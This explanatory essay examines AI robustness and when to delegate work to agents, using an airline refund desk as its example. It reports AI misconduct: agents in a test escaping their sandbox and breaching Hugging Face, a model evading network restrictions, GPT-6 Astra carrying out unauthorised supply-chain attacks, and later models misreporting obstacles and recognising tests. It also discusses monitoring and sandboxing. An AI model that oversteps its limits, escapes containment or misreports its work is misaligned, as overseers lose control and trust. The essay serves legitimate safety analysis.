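Helper models have given high marks to gibberish, which is one reason developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. People can make the same kind of mistake, as when a system fooled its human raters by learning to look as if it was grasping an object. The essay rates the risk as high when the helper's score drives the training, and low to medium when the main model only imitates human examples or the helper only inspects it. These ratings are the researchers' judgements.

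One reply is that the helper only has to be right about what the main model currently produces, and people can correct it with new ratings as training goes on. According to the essay, this should work if people notice the helper's mistakes in time, but it is less likely to work if the main model finds those mistakes faster than people can correct them, or if its work is too difficult for people to judge. Training on human ratings has produced very useful commercial models, which supports the reply, but mostly for work that people can still judge.

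The essay also gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It gives a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. On these odds, there is an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable.

Robustness being "solved" here means only that attackers can't, in practice, exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. An attacker could still trick a system into giving him 10% more in every trade, and the airline could go on losing money to fraud.

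The argument that robustness will be solved after transformative AI arrives rests partly on the history of cryptography. People broke each other's ciphers for centuries, and the standard that the United States adopted in the 1970s was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor still appears secure. Robustness could likewise be hard to achieve but last once achieved. The argument that it will never be solved is that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders.

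These odds are subjective and date from March 2023. Since then, commercial systems have become much harder to break, which is a reason to raise the 20%. But the UK AI Security Institute has still broken every system it has tested. And anyone who now expects transformative AI sooner than they did in 2023 should expect less time to solve the problem before it arrives.

FAR.AI's essay doesn't conclude that robustness must come first. It says that a main model with the right aims wouldn't necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it. It also favors training methods that tolerate fragile helpers over making the helpers robust. For example, developers could use several different kinds of helpers, so that one might flag a problem when another is fooled. Whenever they correct a helper, they could also restore an earlier version of the main model and repeat the training from there.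 The main model then wouldn't keep what it learned from exploits the helper failed to catch the first time.

### People make mistakes too

Airlines already delegate refunds to clerks, who are inconsistent and sometimes deceived. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that some cult members have lost their possessions, freedom and even their lives through manipulation. If people this fallible can work unsupervised, it seems unfair to demand near-perfection from an AI agent.

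This objection is right that an agent should be compared with the clerk the airline actually has, not with an ideal one. If that clerk catches only half of the agent's mistakes, for example, the agent needs a 99.0% success rate to work alone, rather than the 99.5% it would need if the clerk caught them all.

But software can be riskier than a person with the same error rate, because attackers can try far more often against it. Suppose a fraudster can phone the refund desk 40 times a day and fools a clerk 5% of the time. At $500 per refund, he makes $1,000 a day. If he can email the agent 10,000 times a day, he makes $25,000 a day even if it falls for only 0.5% of his attempts.

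Clerks also differ from each other. A story that fools one may not fool the next, and a clerk who keeps seeing the same story will probably mention it to a colleague. Copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, and they don't tell each other what they've seen unless the airline arranges it. FAR.AI's essay suggests that people may have similar weaknesses that nobody finds because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is hard to inspect. If so, people are safer partly because attackers can't practise on a copy of them.

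Airlines have also had a long time to build procedures that guard against human weaknesses, such as payment limits, second signatures and audits. Many of these would work for agents too. The comparison with people is therefore a good reason to judge the whole refund desk, along with its procedures, but a weak argument for giving an agent a clerk's authority just because it makes fewer mistakes. A fair test would send the same honest and fraudulent claims to the clerk and the agent, and let the fraudsters adapt to each.

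### Cheap mistakes and outside safeguards

Unreliable systems already do useful work where mistakes do little harm, so the argument for robustness applies only where failures are serious. But it is hard to know in advance which mistakes will be minor. A misfiled message might cost $4 to correct, unless it is a legal notice with a deadline. Even answering questions can do harm, and Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

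A more serious objection is that an airline can let a fragile model work unsupervised if the surrounding software limits the damage, for example by sending refunds only to the original card. This defeats the fourth step as stated, because the system can be robust even if the model isn't. FAR.AI's essay makes a similar point about training, but adds that some small core must still be trustworthy. At the refund desk, that core is the payment software.

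Safeguards against accidental mistakes may fail, however, when a capable agent looks for a way around them. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the agents were trying to complete their assignment.

OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other computers) alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors all internal use that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's aims. Once people use the model for real work, which requires more access, OpenAI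 relies more on the model's aims and on limits in the surrounding software.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the warning quickly. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Someone still has to give that order, and most of the delay in September may have come before anyone did.

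### What kind of failure is exceeding authority?

An agent that goes beyond what its user authorised could be unreliable, have the wrong aims (a failure of alignment) or have too much access (a failure of containment). Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

| Kind of failure | Typical sign | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The agent respects a limit on most runs but misses it on others | Clearer instructions, repeated testing, checks on doubtful actions |
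| Alignment | The agent's reasoning acknowledges the limit, but it goes ahead | Changes to what training rewards |
| Containment | The agent can cross the limit whenever it tries | Less access, better isolation |

One event can belong in all three rows. The Hugging Face breach was certainly a failure of containment, since the agents got out. Random slips are a poor explanation for the rest. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved, which suggests a shared cause, such as training that rewarded finishing the task by any means.

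Tests of GPT-6 Astra provide clearer evidence about alignment. The AI Security Institute ran the model through simulated security exercises and counted how often it carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). Eastern Eye reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. Some attacks continued after the model had been told that anything not listed was off limits. In some runs, Astra identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

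Misunderstanding can't explain those runs. But Astra completed no such attack in about 70% of runs, so its behaviour was also inconsistent. The Institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

Organisations also classify such behaviour differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists obeying restrictions under alignment, and jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness. Rabanser and colleagues count any broken rule, whatever its cause, against an agent's safety score, one of their four parts of reliability. A company that asks its supplier only about robustness might therefore not learn that an agent exceeds its authority.

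An airline can act the same day by withdrawing access that the agent doesn't need, and investigate the cause afterwards. It needs to know the cause before it restores the access, because clearer instructions won't help much if the agent had understood the old ones.

### A robust agent with the wrong aim

Making an agent more robust could make it more dangerous if it has the wrong aim. A refund agent that has learned to satisfy whoever is writing, rather than to pay valid claims, does less damage if unusual claims and software faults often stop it. A robust version would pay dishonest claims however they were worded, and despite any software faults.

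If the airline measures robustness by the result it intended and its tests include dishonest claims, such an agent isn't robust, because it fails when a passenger lies. But it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of honest claims, however varied their wording. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could also pass.

Some forms of robustness may encourage agents to exceed their authority. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent that handles faults well. When a search fails, it tries again, then switches to another search engine, and finally reports that one source was unavailable. This is what its user wants if the search engine has broken down. But if payment software rejects a refund because it exceeds the $500 limit, an agent with the same habit might split the refund into two payments. A fault and a deliberate restriction can look much alike to the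 agent, since both are error messages that keep it from finishing the task.

Robustness tests should therefore include obstacles the agent should respect, as well as faults it should overcome. An agent that gets past both is more dangerous than one that gives up at both. The objection shows that robustness isn't sufficient for delegation, and that developers should be surer of an agent's aims before they make it more persistent. But a fragile agent with good aims can still be unsafe, because attackers can give it a bad instruction.

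### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

More capable models have often been more reliable. In the Princeton study, newer models broke far fewer rules and were better calibrated. Someone could reasonably conclude that capability is a good enough guide to what people can delegate, even if models are still far from perfectly reliable.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also reported what it had done less accurately than its predecessor. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the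 model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

Jain linked the problem to an improvement in the model's persistence. The model had become less "lazy", or less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, and OpenAI found it hard to encourage this while keeping the model within its authority. Capability and reliability can therefore conflict, at least for a time. One model is weak evidence of a general trend, but it shows that a company can't assume a more capable version will be safer to leave unsupervised.

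OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra help to distinguish the roles of capability and reliability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This capability put it in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released it. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

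Robustness shouldn't replace capability as the deciding condition for delegation, because a company needs to know both how capable and how reliable an agent is before it delegates anything. Capability affects what the agent's work is worth and, together with its access, how much harm its failures could do. Reliability affects how often it fails. If an agent's greater capability enables it to do more damage, it should have to meet a higher standard of reliability.

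OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is a serious weakness for an airline whose clerks read only the agent's summary. Thezvi argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because newer models are better at recognising tests and face harder work. The system card supports the first reason, reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

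A customer also can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, or how often a model may do so and still pass. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company that loses sales by holding a model back has a reason to set the bar low, even if OpenAI didn't do so here.

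A developer that withholds a model from the public must still decide whether to delegate work to it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report is based on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The sources' fears aren't a measurement of risk, but Anthropic is right, because a company's own agents may have access to its code and research, and the Hugging Face breach happened in a test, not in a product.

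### What companies let agents do

Companies that use agents have to make similar decisions with much less information. In July and August 2026, VentureBeat surveyed businesses about agents that change production systems, the live software that a company and its customers use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents.

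| Position on changes without human review | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Already allow them for certain low-risk agents or changes | 32% |
| Building towards this within a year | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 42% |

The first two groups' combined share fell from 75% in July to 56%, while the share that expects to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. The headline figure therefore includes many companies that don't yet let agents do this. Those that do allow it restrict it to low-risk work, in line with the delegation rule.

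The fall is large, but the survey is weak evidence about companies in general. The 140 respondents in August were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they weren't the same people as in July. About 118 of them worked at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group also included more people with the final say on buying AI, though the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The Hugging Face breach in July could have made companies more cautious, but the survey didn't establish the cause of the fall.

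In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents or other AI features before deploying them said that at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past year. This isn't a failure rate, because companies that deploy more features are more likely to have had at least one such failure. It also doesn't distinguish fragile agents from poor tests. But it suggests that passing an internal test is often not enough to justify removing the human reviewer, and many of these companies seem to agree. When asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, the most common answer, and 26% chose tools for monitoring systems in use.
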